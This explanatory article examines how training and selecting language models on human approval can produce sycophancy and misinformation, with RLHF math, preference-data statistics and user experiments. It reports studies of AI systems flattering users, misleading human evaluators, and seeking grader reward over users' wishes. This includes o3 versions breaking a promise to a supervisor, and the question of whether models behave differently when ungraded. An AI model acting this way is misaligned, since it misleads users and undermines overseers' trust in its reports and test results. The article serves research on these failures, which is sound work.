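# Sycophancy and misinformation in language models optimised for approval, engagement and market success

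## How language models are trained on what people like

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which fragment of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on these models. The companies that build them use human reactions at several points. Paid workers compare answers, users press a thumbs-up button, and product teams check how many people return to the chatbot before choosing a new version. People tend to like agreement and reassurance, but an answer can offer both and still be wrong. Researchers call one form of this problem *sycophancy*. The evidence is mixed on whether training and selecting models on approval makes them less accurate.

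### From raw text to a preferred answer

Training starts with *pretraining*. Developers run the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its internal numbers (its *weights*) so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. The pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but is bad at answering questions. In an example from Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta, continues the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model that has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

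That further training is called *post-training*, the stage in which developers train the model to behave as an assistant. They first show it example conversations with good answers, which mostly teaches the question-and-answer format. They then tune it on preferences between answers. For tasks such as mathematics, they also use a program to check answers and reward the correct ones, whether or not anybody likes them. This method's share of post-training has grown quickly since 2024. But a program can't check the answers to many of the things people ask a chatbot, and preferences shape much of how the model responds to those.

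A *reward signal* is any score that training uses to make some answers more likely and others less likely. A preference between two answers can become such a score. For example, Lambert's book includes the prompt "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking", with two candidate answers that give nearly the same advice in very different tones. One bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking. The other calls the panic a normal reaction, suggests one practice run and choosing one or two main points, and then gives the user permission to rest.

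Suppose a paid rater reads both and picks the warm one. The rater may have marked how strong the preference was, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers commonly reduce this to a single fact: warm beat blunt. They collect many such comparisons and use them to train a *reward model*, a second language model that outputs one number for an answer instead of more text. If it gives the warm answer a score *w* and the blunt answer a score *b*, the usual formula (the Bradley-Terry model) turns the gap into a predicted probability that a person will pick the warm one:

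P(warm) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − w))

Training raises this probability for the answers that people actually chose by reducing a penalty, −log P. In an invented example, a reward model that initially scores the warm answer 0.4 and the blunt one 0.6 predicts a 45% chance that a rater picks the warm one, and the penalty is about 0.80. After many comparisons that favour the warm answer, the scores might be 1.1 and 0.1, which raises the predicted chance to 73% and lowers the penalty to about 0.31. Adding ten points to both scores would change neither figure, because only the gap between the scores matters. A score therefore measures how an answer compares with its rivals, and it has no zero point that means "true" or "good". Lambert points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only preferred to the alternative shown, and sometimes both are wrong.

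In the final step, the chatbot model writes several answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then adjusts the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. No person reads these answers; the reward model's estimate of what a rater would choose is used instead. Because a model can learn to produce strange text that happens to score well, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the model they started with. After training on enough prompts like this, the chatbot gives a nervous speaker the warm answer. The whole procedure is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF.

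*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production teams keep revising the preference data and the reward models, so post-training is an ongoing process. Developers also use language models alongside people to compare answers, which is cheap and scales well but may pass on the judging model's biases. Outsiders do not know how much of the preference data behind the leading models comes from people.

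### Who gives the signals, and what they can check

Paid comparisons are expensive. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, as a small one. Companies can collect user reactions just by running the service, which is one reason to want them. Engineers at Meta give a better reason in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), where they argue that raters who follow a company's guidelines may not share the priorities of the people who use the product. This seems right but incomplete. A user who asks for advice about a presentation can find out the next day whether it worked, which a rater cannot do. But a rater with time and a search engine can check a date or a dosage, while a user often cannot, since they asked because they did not know the answer.

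| Signal | Who gives it | How soon | What the giver can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid comparison | A rater working to written guidelines | At once | Facts, if time and instructions allow; not how the advice turned out |
| Thumbs up or down, emoji | A user who bothers to react | Seconds or minutes | Tone, fit to their own situation, sometimes whether a piece of code runs |
| Side-by-side choice in a product | A user who receives two answers | Seconds | Visible differences between the two |
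| Public leaderboard vote | A visitor comparing two unnamed models | Seconds | The same, though the visitor can pick a question they know the answer to |
| Continuing or returning | Every user, mostly without meaning to | Minutes to weeks | Possibly whether earlier answers held up |
| Purchase or subscription | A customer | Days to months | Price, general usefulness, faults that show in use |
| Ballot | A voter whom a campaign's messages reached | Weeks to months | Very little about any single claim |

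The bottom two rows, purchases and votes, differ in kind from the rest. A purchase can show what someone thinks of the chatbot itself, as when they pay for a subscription, or of another product that a model helped to sell. A vote can only show what someone thinks of a candidate that a model helped to promote, and it combines the effect of the model's text with that of everything else the voter knows about the candidate.

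Slower signals give users more time to find out whether an answer was true, but they also reflect habit, price and the lack of a better option. Quick signals come from an unrepresentative sample. Meta's chatbot lets users attach a heart to a message, and Han and colleagues found that only about 0.1% of messages get one. The hearts cluster in companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often use them to close a conversation. The engineers still had some reason to treat a heart as a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing actually wanted. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day messages with a heart was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active between days 8 and 14. For thumbs up the figure was 5%, and a similar rise in thumbs down was associated with 7% lower odds. These correlations account for how much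 a person used the chatbot on the first day, but not for other differences between enthusiastic users and the rest. They also link one form of approval, reacting to a message, to another, continued use. The reward model that Han and colleagues trained on hearts was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and they judged it useful mainly for tone and style.

Paid raters' choices also depend on their instructions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained models for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was engagement, meaning measured use of the product, and annotators ranked pairs of answers by how engaging they were. "Human feedback" of this kind has the same data format whether raters carefully check facts or choose the livelier reply.

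### Three routes from a signal to a model's behaviour

The most direct way to use the signal is as a *training reward*, though it is rarely the only one. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answers among the things the company considers in training ChatGPT, and adds that their relative weights shape the result. Han and colleagues gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and trained three versions with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. A signal can also be used less directly, to choose which examples the model learns from. Nie and colleagues had candidate models write several answers to real users' messages and kept the best-scoring ones as training examples. To select them, they used predictions of whether the user would give a thumbs up and whether the user would send another message within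 ten minutes.

Companies also use such signals to decide which version to release. The standard tool is the A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a product to random groups of users and compares their behaviour. Nie and colleagues ran one for a week on each new model, typically with 10% of traffic on each side. They measured breadth (roughly, how regularly people used the chatbots) and depth (how much active users used them). They checked accuracy separately, with standard benchmarks before release. Of eight models that Meta deployed this way after the public launch, seven beat the previous version. The exception was version 12. On users' messages, the reward model scored its answers above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate, yet depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The A/B test revealed this failure in the training reward only because engagement fell, and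 a more engaging but less truthful version would have passed it.

A company can estimate how much users will like a model before any of them see it. Han and colleagues scored ten successive models on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts and found a correlation of 0.95 between the predicted and actual change in hearts from users. They proposed using the score, alongside checks on factuality and safety, to decide whether to release a model. OpenAI has looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns in small A/B tests. In April 2025, favourable results helped persuade it to go ahead with a launch that it reversed within days.

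Revenue is the slowest route by which people's preferences shape language models. Products that people pay for, or that keep an audience, survive and attract further investment, while others close. OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it does not measure success by time spent, but does pay attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and expects those whom ChatGPT helps to subscribe. This is a statement of intent by an interested party. However, this selection does not depend on intent, and would happen even at a company that never trained its models on thumbs-up ratings. It could also favour accuracy, if customers notice errors and leave.

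Removing user feedback from the training reward therefore removes only one of the ways user approval can shape a model. If a company trains ten versions without that feedback and then releases the one users like best, it has still selected for approval, though more coarsely.

### Sycophancy and its neighbours

*Sycophancy*, in a language model, is a shift in an answer towards what the user believes or wants to hear, beyond what the evidence warrants. Researchers have not settled on a single definition. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature and found five ways of measuring it, including telling the model about the user's background and asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. None of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. Batzner and colleagues also object that the word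 ordinarily implies calculated insincerity, and they would prefer "agreeableness bias" when human perception has not been measured. The objection is fair, but the older term is established, and the definition above leaves out motive.

*Misinformation* is false or misleading claims, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. *Disinformation* is misinformation spread in order to mislead, though some studies of language models apply the word to any fabricated claim. *Deception* is causing a false belief because that belief serves some end. People disagree about whether a language model can have ends of its own, so it is easier to ask whether its training or instructions favoured the false belief because of some benefit it would bring. *Persuasion* is changing what people think or do by communicating with them, and it can rely entirely on true statements and good arguments.

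Suppose a user is sure that antibiotics will cure their cold, and the model replies with sympathy, says the mistake is common, and explains that antibiotics do not act on viruses. This reply is not sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) likewise counts warmth, politeness and appropriate empathy as sycophancy only when the agreement or support comes at the cost of independent judgement or due correction. The warm answer to the nervous speaker is not sycophantic for the same reason.

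Now suppose the reply to the same user contains only true sentences. It says that antibiotics have saved millions of lives and that doctors do sometimes prescribe them to people with colds, and it leaves out the viruses. On the definition in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, which does not require a factual error, this is sycophantic, and it is misinformation too, because it misleads. The judgement depends on the request, though. A student who asks for the best case for one side of a debate, and gets it, has received what they asked for. A fact-checker who marks sentences one at a time would miss the problem in the antibiotics reply. The method in *Pander Score* (2026) has a better chance, because it looks at how much support the whole response conveys for a claim. For each model and each claim it fits, in effect, a straight line

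c = α + βv

where *v* is the stance that the user's prompt implies and *c* is the confidence that the model's response expresses. The slope β shows how far the model's expressed confidence moves with the user's. If it is near zero, believers and doubters get much the same answer.

From outside, a model that changes its answer after a good argument can look just like one that gives in to pressure. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose judging the change by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is right. Good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and a user's unsupported claim is sometimes true. They tested four recent models on multiple-choice questions, adding a claim in favour of a different answer and varying who made it. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5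 78%, so Opus 5 looks much less sycophantic. But when the same suggestion came from a credible source, the figures were 27% and 98%, and those cases included some where the model's first answer was wrong and it should have changed it. A low sycophancy score may therefore partly reflect a tendency to keep an answer even when there is good reason to change it.

The same experiments cast some doubt on the idea that the models were seeking approval. Shapira and colleagues told the models in one condition that the user would see the answer, and in another that only a private grader would. The models' answers shifted towards the user's false belief by about the same amount in both conditions. The experiments used factual questions with fixed options, so the result may not apply to praise for somebody's poem or business plan.

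A model that gives everyone the wrong year for a treaty, whatever they believe and however they ask, has made a plain error. The answer is misinformation but not sycophancy, and it is not deception either unless something in the model's training favoured that false year. In the terms of *Pander Score*, α is wrong and β is zero. Models make many mistakes of this sort for reasons unrelated to approval, such as gaps in the pretraining text, so a count of false statements cannot by itself show that approval was the cause. Showing that requires comparing answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion attached, or answers from the same model before and after training on the approval signal.

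## Why an approved answer can differ from an accurate one

The argument that training on approval makes a model sycophantic has four premises:

1. People often cannot check whether an answer is true.
2. Between answers they cannot check, they choose the agreeable or confident one slightly more often.
3. Training turns this slight preference into a large change in how often the model agrees.
4. Nothing else in the reward offsets it.

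The argument could hold even if nobody wanted flattery and raters chose the truth whenever they recognised it. Each premise is true in some settings. The last premise is the easiest to make false, because developers decide what goes into the reward.

### What people can check

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to difficult questions and programming problems were correct, then compared their verdicts with the known solutions. A standard RLHF procedure, not intended to produce a misleading model, made the model better at convincing these people but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs.

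The participants' ten minutes may have been more time than most people take to judge a chatbot's answer, since people who tap a thumbs-up button do so within seconds or minutes. A programmer with an afternoon to spare can test the code, and someone who follows bad travel advice finds out at the airport, but these discoveries mostly come too late to affect the rating. Automatic checking helps little here, because training still relies on human preferences for the questions that are hardest to check.

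Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) collected 266 misconceptions for an early Anthropic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They asked crowd workers without internet access to choose between two replies to a user who held one of these misconceptions. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed persuasively. The workers still tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

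Similarly, the reward model behind Claude 2 usually scored the explained correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time. The agreeing replies were unusually persuasive because Sharma and colleagues had picked each as the best-scoring of 4,096 attempts. The agreeing reply scored higher than a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. A true answer can therefore score lower because it is less helpful, rather than because raters dislike the truth.

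### How strong the preference for agreement is

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a preference for agreement in ordinary training data. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset and used GPT-4 to compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changed the chance that a rater preferred an answer, with the other features held fixed. The largest effects were about 6%. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

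Unlike that analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separated agreement with users who were right from agreement with users who were wrong, using three collections of human choices. HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset, comes from crowd workers who chose answers as if they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena is a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Community Alignment, designed to study diverse values, comes from annotators in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid.

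| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer was more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Both equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Preferred answer was less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Gap on valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Gap on contested factual claims | +9.8 points | +7.8 points | +1.1 points |
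| Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and about 52% in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was justified, because raters should prefer an answer that agrees with a correct claim, and the preference was often strongest on such claims. But Chatbot Arena visitors also strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral and interpersonal claims, whereas Community Alignment's annotators slightly preferred pushback. The preference for unwarranted agreement therefore depends on who is choosing and what they have been asked to do.

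Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model trained mostly on examples where the user was right might learn to score agreement highly in general, even when the user is wrong. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a model on the three collections.

A rater might choose agreement over truth for at least two reasons. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) suggests that a supportive answer may feel better, even to a rater who does not share the user's belief. Or the rater may share the belief and think the wrong answer is right. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when people judge answers to their own questions, as with a thumbs-up button. The 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena, where visitors do this, fits that conjecture. However, on contested factual claims the gap was slightly larger in HH-RLHF, which does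 not fit. Experiments that let people choose between more and less sycophantic assistants test the preference more directly than old datasets do.

### How a small preference grows

Suppose a user is mistaken, and the model can either agree or correct them. Raters choose the agreeing answer 55% of the time. For a reward model to reproduce this under the Bradley-Terry formula, it must score the agreeing answer higher by

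g = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Training then looks for the model that earns the most reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let *p₀* be the share of agreeing answers at the start and *p* the share after training. The usual penalty is a weight β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. (This β has nothing to do with the slope in *Pander Score*.) Apart from a constant, training maximises

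pg − β [ p ln(p / p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − p₀)) ]

At the maximum the derivative with respect to *p* is zero, which gives

p / (1 − p) = p₀ / (1 − p₀) × e^(g/β)

Training multiplies the odds of the agreeing answer by e^(g/β). As an illustration, suppose g = 0.2 and the model starts by agreeing 20% of the time, which is odds of 0.25. With β = 0.1, the multiplier is about 7.4 and the share of agreeing answers rises to about 65%. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.05, the multiplier is about 55 and the share rises to about 93%.

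A model that imitated the raters' choices would agree 55% of the time. Reinforcement learning instead rewards the more popular answer as the better one, so the model learns to give it as often as the penalty allows. With no penalty, the best policy would be to agree every time, even if raters had preferred agreement by only 51% to 49%.

The formula describes where an idealised training process would end. Developers train for a limited time, on many kinds of question at once, with a reward model that has learned from finite data, so a real model may stop well short of the calculated share. The formula is more useful for showing the direction in which training changes a model's answers than for predicting the size of the change in a product.

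### When the argument fails

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove a general version for any trait an answer might have. Let *t* be 1 for answers with the trait and 0 for the rest, and let *r* be the reward. With β as the penalty weight, the change in the trait's share is

Cov(t, e^(r/β)) / E[e^(r/β)]

where the covariance and the average run over the answers that the starting model would give. The denominator is always positive, so the trait becomes more common if and only if it has a positive covariance with the exponentiated reward. When training is very light, this comes close to asking whether answers with the trait have a higher average reward. The same reasoning applies to accuracy, length, politeness or anything else. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, with tests on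 several reinforcement learning pipelines.

The argument therefore fails whenever corrections earn enough reward. It is also weak if the starting model almost never agrees with the false claim, because the reward then has very little agreement to amplify. If the 20% in the example were 0.1%, training with β = 0.1 would raise it only to about 0.7%.

Training can make agreement more common even when agreeing answers score lower on average than the correction. Suppose nine in ten of the model's possible agreeing answers each beat the correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is gushing and wins only 1% of the time. The agreeing answers then have a slightly lower average score than the correction, and extremely light training would make agreement a little rarer. But at β = 0.1, training almost eliminates the gushing answers and strongly favours the other agreeing ones, so agreement rises from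 20% to about 93%. Under strong optimisation, the result depends on the highest-scoring agreeing answers, so a reward model that gives crude flattery low scores may still encourage subtler flattery.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Generating more answers and keeping the best-scoring one made sycophancy more common on these prompts and less common on the others. A single overall rate can hide both effects, and developers using the same reward model will get different results if their users ask different mixes of the two kinds of question.

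This helps to explain why Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects three years earlier. When they used Claude 2's reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, this reduced *mimicry sycophancy*, which means repeating a user's mistake, such as crediting a poem to the wrong poet. But mimicry increased during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. The covariance depends on both the reward and what the starting model tends to write, so one reward model can have opposite effects on two models. Claude 2 was also somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining or the example conversations probably contributed.

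### Goodhart's law

This amplification is a case of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the common wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), optimising a proxy in reinforcement learning typically improves behaviour up to some threshold and then makes it worse. Approval is a useful proxy before that threshold. Raters usually prefer clear, on-topic answers, and a model that learns only this preference from them improves.

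How bad the later part gets depends on the errors in the proxy. Suppose that an answer's approval score equals its true quality plus an error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare, and *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the link between score and quality among the highest-scoring answers fades only very slowly. If the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, the link turns negative. Most of the top answers then score highly because of a huge error, and selecting harder makes quality worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on quality, which matters for approval because how pleasing an answer is can easily depend on whether it is true.

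The penalty for moving away from the starting model may not prevent this when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, according to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), because a model can then get a very high score, with no gain in real quality, while staying close to where it started. Rewards with an upper limit or light-tailed errors avoid that outcome, but not ordinary amplification. In the 55% example, which has only two scores, 0.20 apart, agreement still rises from 20% to 93% when the penalty is weak.

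### What could offset the preference

Developers can reward accuracy as well as approval. OpenAI includes correctness among its training signals, and even the raters in HH-RLHF rewarded truthfulness to some extent. Suppose a second reward in the worked example subtracts 0.3 whenever the model agrees with the mistaken user. The gap changes from +0.20 to −0.10, and the share of agreeing answers falls from 20% to about 8% at β = 0.1. If the developer halves that penalty, the share rises to about 29%.

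| Penalty on agreement | Share of agreeing answers, β = 0.1 | Share of agreeing answers, β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 93% |
| 0.15 | 29% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 8% | 3% |

The break-even point is a penalty of 0.20, equal to the gap. At 0.15, sycophancy still grows from its starting level of 20%. A change to an apparently unrelated part of the reward can therefore allow sycophancy to grow if it dilutes the penalty. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia prove that a penalty of exactly the break-even size stops sycophancy from growing while moving the model as little as possible from what training would otherwise have produced.

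A penalty for agreeing with users is hard to apply because it should fall only on agreement with users who are wrong, which requires a way to identify their errors during training. Penalising all agreement would teach the model to contradict users who are right. Agreement can also be implicit, through what an answer leaves out or how gently it phrases a doubt. Any automatic detector will miss some implicit agreement, and training against the detector favours whatever it misses.

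Later outcomes could in principle correct the reward without a detector. For example, someone who took bad advice about a job may regret it within a month. But Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that companies rarely see what happens after a conversation. Finding out requires follow-up, and even then it is hard to tell which of many replies led to the outcome. Immediate reactions are plentiful and easy to train on, so companies tend to rely on them instead.

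Another option is to replace human raters with a language model that follows written criteria. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia take their results to support this sort of approach. But the criteria can contain the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write grading rubrics for 20 attractive values, including empathy and supportiveness. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

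They then trained some copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with each rubric and others with a rubric that favoured the opposite value. After 10 training steps, the copies trained with the value-promoting rubrics agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. After 1,000 steps, the difference was 2.95 points (39.88% against 36.93%) and was in the same direction for all 20 values. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.89%. The bias therefore grew with training, as the theory predicts, but remained small. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had selected these values because they expected them to produce sycophancy. For 20 values chosen at random, the differences went in both directions.

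In the same study, placing a short profile of the user just before the question had a larger effect, although it involved no training. It raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points across 14 models. The reward may have made the models responsive to such profiles, but it cannot fully explain how often a deployed chatbot agrees. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models a company that wants to look reliable and shows that removing every reward for agreement would not necessarily prevent sycophancy.

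### Pleasing a grader and pleasing a user

The covariance result applies to a model that has no information about being scored. Such a model picks up whatever habits earned reward, and agreeing with users may be one of them. A more capable model could also learn to infer what its *grader*, the process that scores its outputs, rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this *reward-seeking*. When the user does the grading, it looks the same as sycophancy. The two differ when the grader rewards something other than what the user wants. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an odd number, but stray metadata describes a grader that rewards even ones, and the model gives an even number.

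The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, measured this by training two copies of a model to hold different beliefs about their grader. The training used invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing a task at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then attempted a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish the task. If the grader's supposed preferences influence the model more than the leadership's, the first copy should break its promise more often.

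Højmark and colleagues applied this to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. With an early version, the copy that had learned that the grader wanted honesty broke its promise 24% of the time, and the other copy did so 40% of the time. With a late version, the figures were 9% and 87%. The late version had broken the promise at a rate close to 87% before it saw any of the documents, so most of the difference came from the first copy's improvement. That improvement depended on a belief about what would be rewarded.

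They also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, in which the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions favoured the grader more strongly over all three, while their preferences among those three changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, and smaller and less consistent on the other two.

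These results are about coding, and Højmark and colleagues do not claim that they apply to conversation. Their method may also be worse at detecting a wish to please users. They tested it on three models, which they had trained to favour the grader, the leadership and the user respectively. It mostly identified the first two correctly, but on three of the four tests the user-pleasing model appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model having learned its role only weakly.

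vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3 but did not find it. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The result counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning of this type produces a reward-seeker, but it does not refute the finding about o3, a different model with different training.

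The distinction affects how much to trust a sycophancy test. A model with a habit of agreeing will probably agree during the test too. A reward-seeking model will correct the user if it predicts that the test rewards correction, but may behave differently when it predicts that nobody is grading or that the grader likes agreement. The supposed audience made little difference in the earlier experiment by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, which suggests habit. But that experiment named the audience in the prompt, which Højmark and colleagues avoided because a capable model may recognise such a statement as part of a test.

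## What users prefer when they can choose

The argument's second premise is that people favour agreement when they cannot check an answer. So far, the evidence for this comes mostly from old datasets in which people chose between answers. In an experiment, researchers can vary how agreeable a chatbot is, assign people to the different versions at random and compare their reactions. Enjoying a conversation, trusting the chatbot and planning to return are separate reactions. None of them is the same as *benefit*, which means being better informed, making better decisions or getting on better with other people as a result.

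### Agreement against disagreement

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how readily models take the user's side. They studied *social sycophancy*, the excessive affirmation of a person's actions, outlook or self-image. A model can do this without agreeing with what the person says. For example, if a user confesses to having done wrong and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it flatters the user by disagreeing with them.

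Cheng and colleagues sent three sets of prompts to 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and several open-weight models. They then used a language model to classify whether each reply endorsed what the user had done or planned to do.

| Prompts | Number | Endorsement by people | Average endorsement by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | about 87% |
| Reddit posts whose authors the community judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
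| Statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal actions | 6,560 | No comparison | 47% |

The paper's best-known figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. Stanford University (2026) explains that this covers the first two sets of prompts. It appears to be a difference in percentage points, because nobody can calculate a relative increase from a human rate of zero. The human rate was zero because Cheng and colleagues picked only posts where the community had blamed the author. The rates also leave out replies that took no clear side. On the everyday requests, the median model gave an explicit verdict only 885 times, so the 87% describes only replies that gave a verdict.

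Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from Reddit, in which the community had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. They read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it for eight turns with an agreeable or a disapproving chatbot. The table gives the estimated effect of the agreeable version, in points on seven-point scales.

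| Outcome | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, supposed author varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
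| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants liked and trusted the agreeable adviser more, and expected to return to it, but were less inclined to make amends. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those given agreeable advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those given disapproving advice. A warmer, more human tone did not change how strongly participants felt they were in the right. They rated a reply higher when they believed a person had written it, but it influenced them no more than when they believed an AI had.

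These experiments had no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but readers often took them as quiet approval. The agreeable chatbot in the third experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do, so the comparison was roughly between the chatbots people already use and one that tells them they behaved badly. A preference for the agreeable chatbot is evidence of what a company would lose by making its chatbot much more critical, but it does not show that people want more agreement than they now get. The experiments also cannot show whether the agreeable chatbot made anyone less conciliatory than they would have been with no advice.

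*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar preference in politics. Its 3,285 participants preferred chatbots that validated their views over ones that challenged them. Brief conversations with the validating chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and certain, while the challenging ones had the opposite effect. Participants also saw the validating chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased, which suggests that people are bad at noticing bias in their own favour.

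Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the three experiments. In the first, 1,083 people talked with GPT-4o about gun control or, in the control group, about pets. The second used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, separated validation from supporting facts, which an agreeable chatbot usually provides together. Some chatbots supplied facts for or against the participant's view, and others only validated it or disagreed with it.

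Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts drove the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, while validation drove their enjoyment. If this holds beyond politics, the qualities people like in a sycophantic chatbot are largely separate from those that mislead them. A company could then add the missing facts and keep the warmth without losing much approval.

In another experiment, Hall and Hart (2026) had 438 people discuss a relationship problem with one of three chatbots. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, a Korean article about the experiment, reports that people whose chatbot affirmed their thinking liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again than those whose chatbot challenged them. But those with the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer replies and developed their thoughts more fully. A company that measured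 engagement by words typed would therefore favour the challenging chatbot, while one that asked about future use would favour the affirming one. Neither measure shows whether people handled the relationship better afterwards.

### Whether people want more agreement than they get

Hall and Hart's third chatbot was a popular model with its default behaviour. According to Lee, it had much the same effects on liking, enjoyment and engagement as the affirming chatbot. People may therefore already get about as much agreement as they want.

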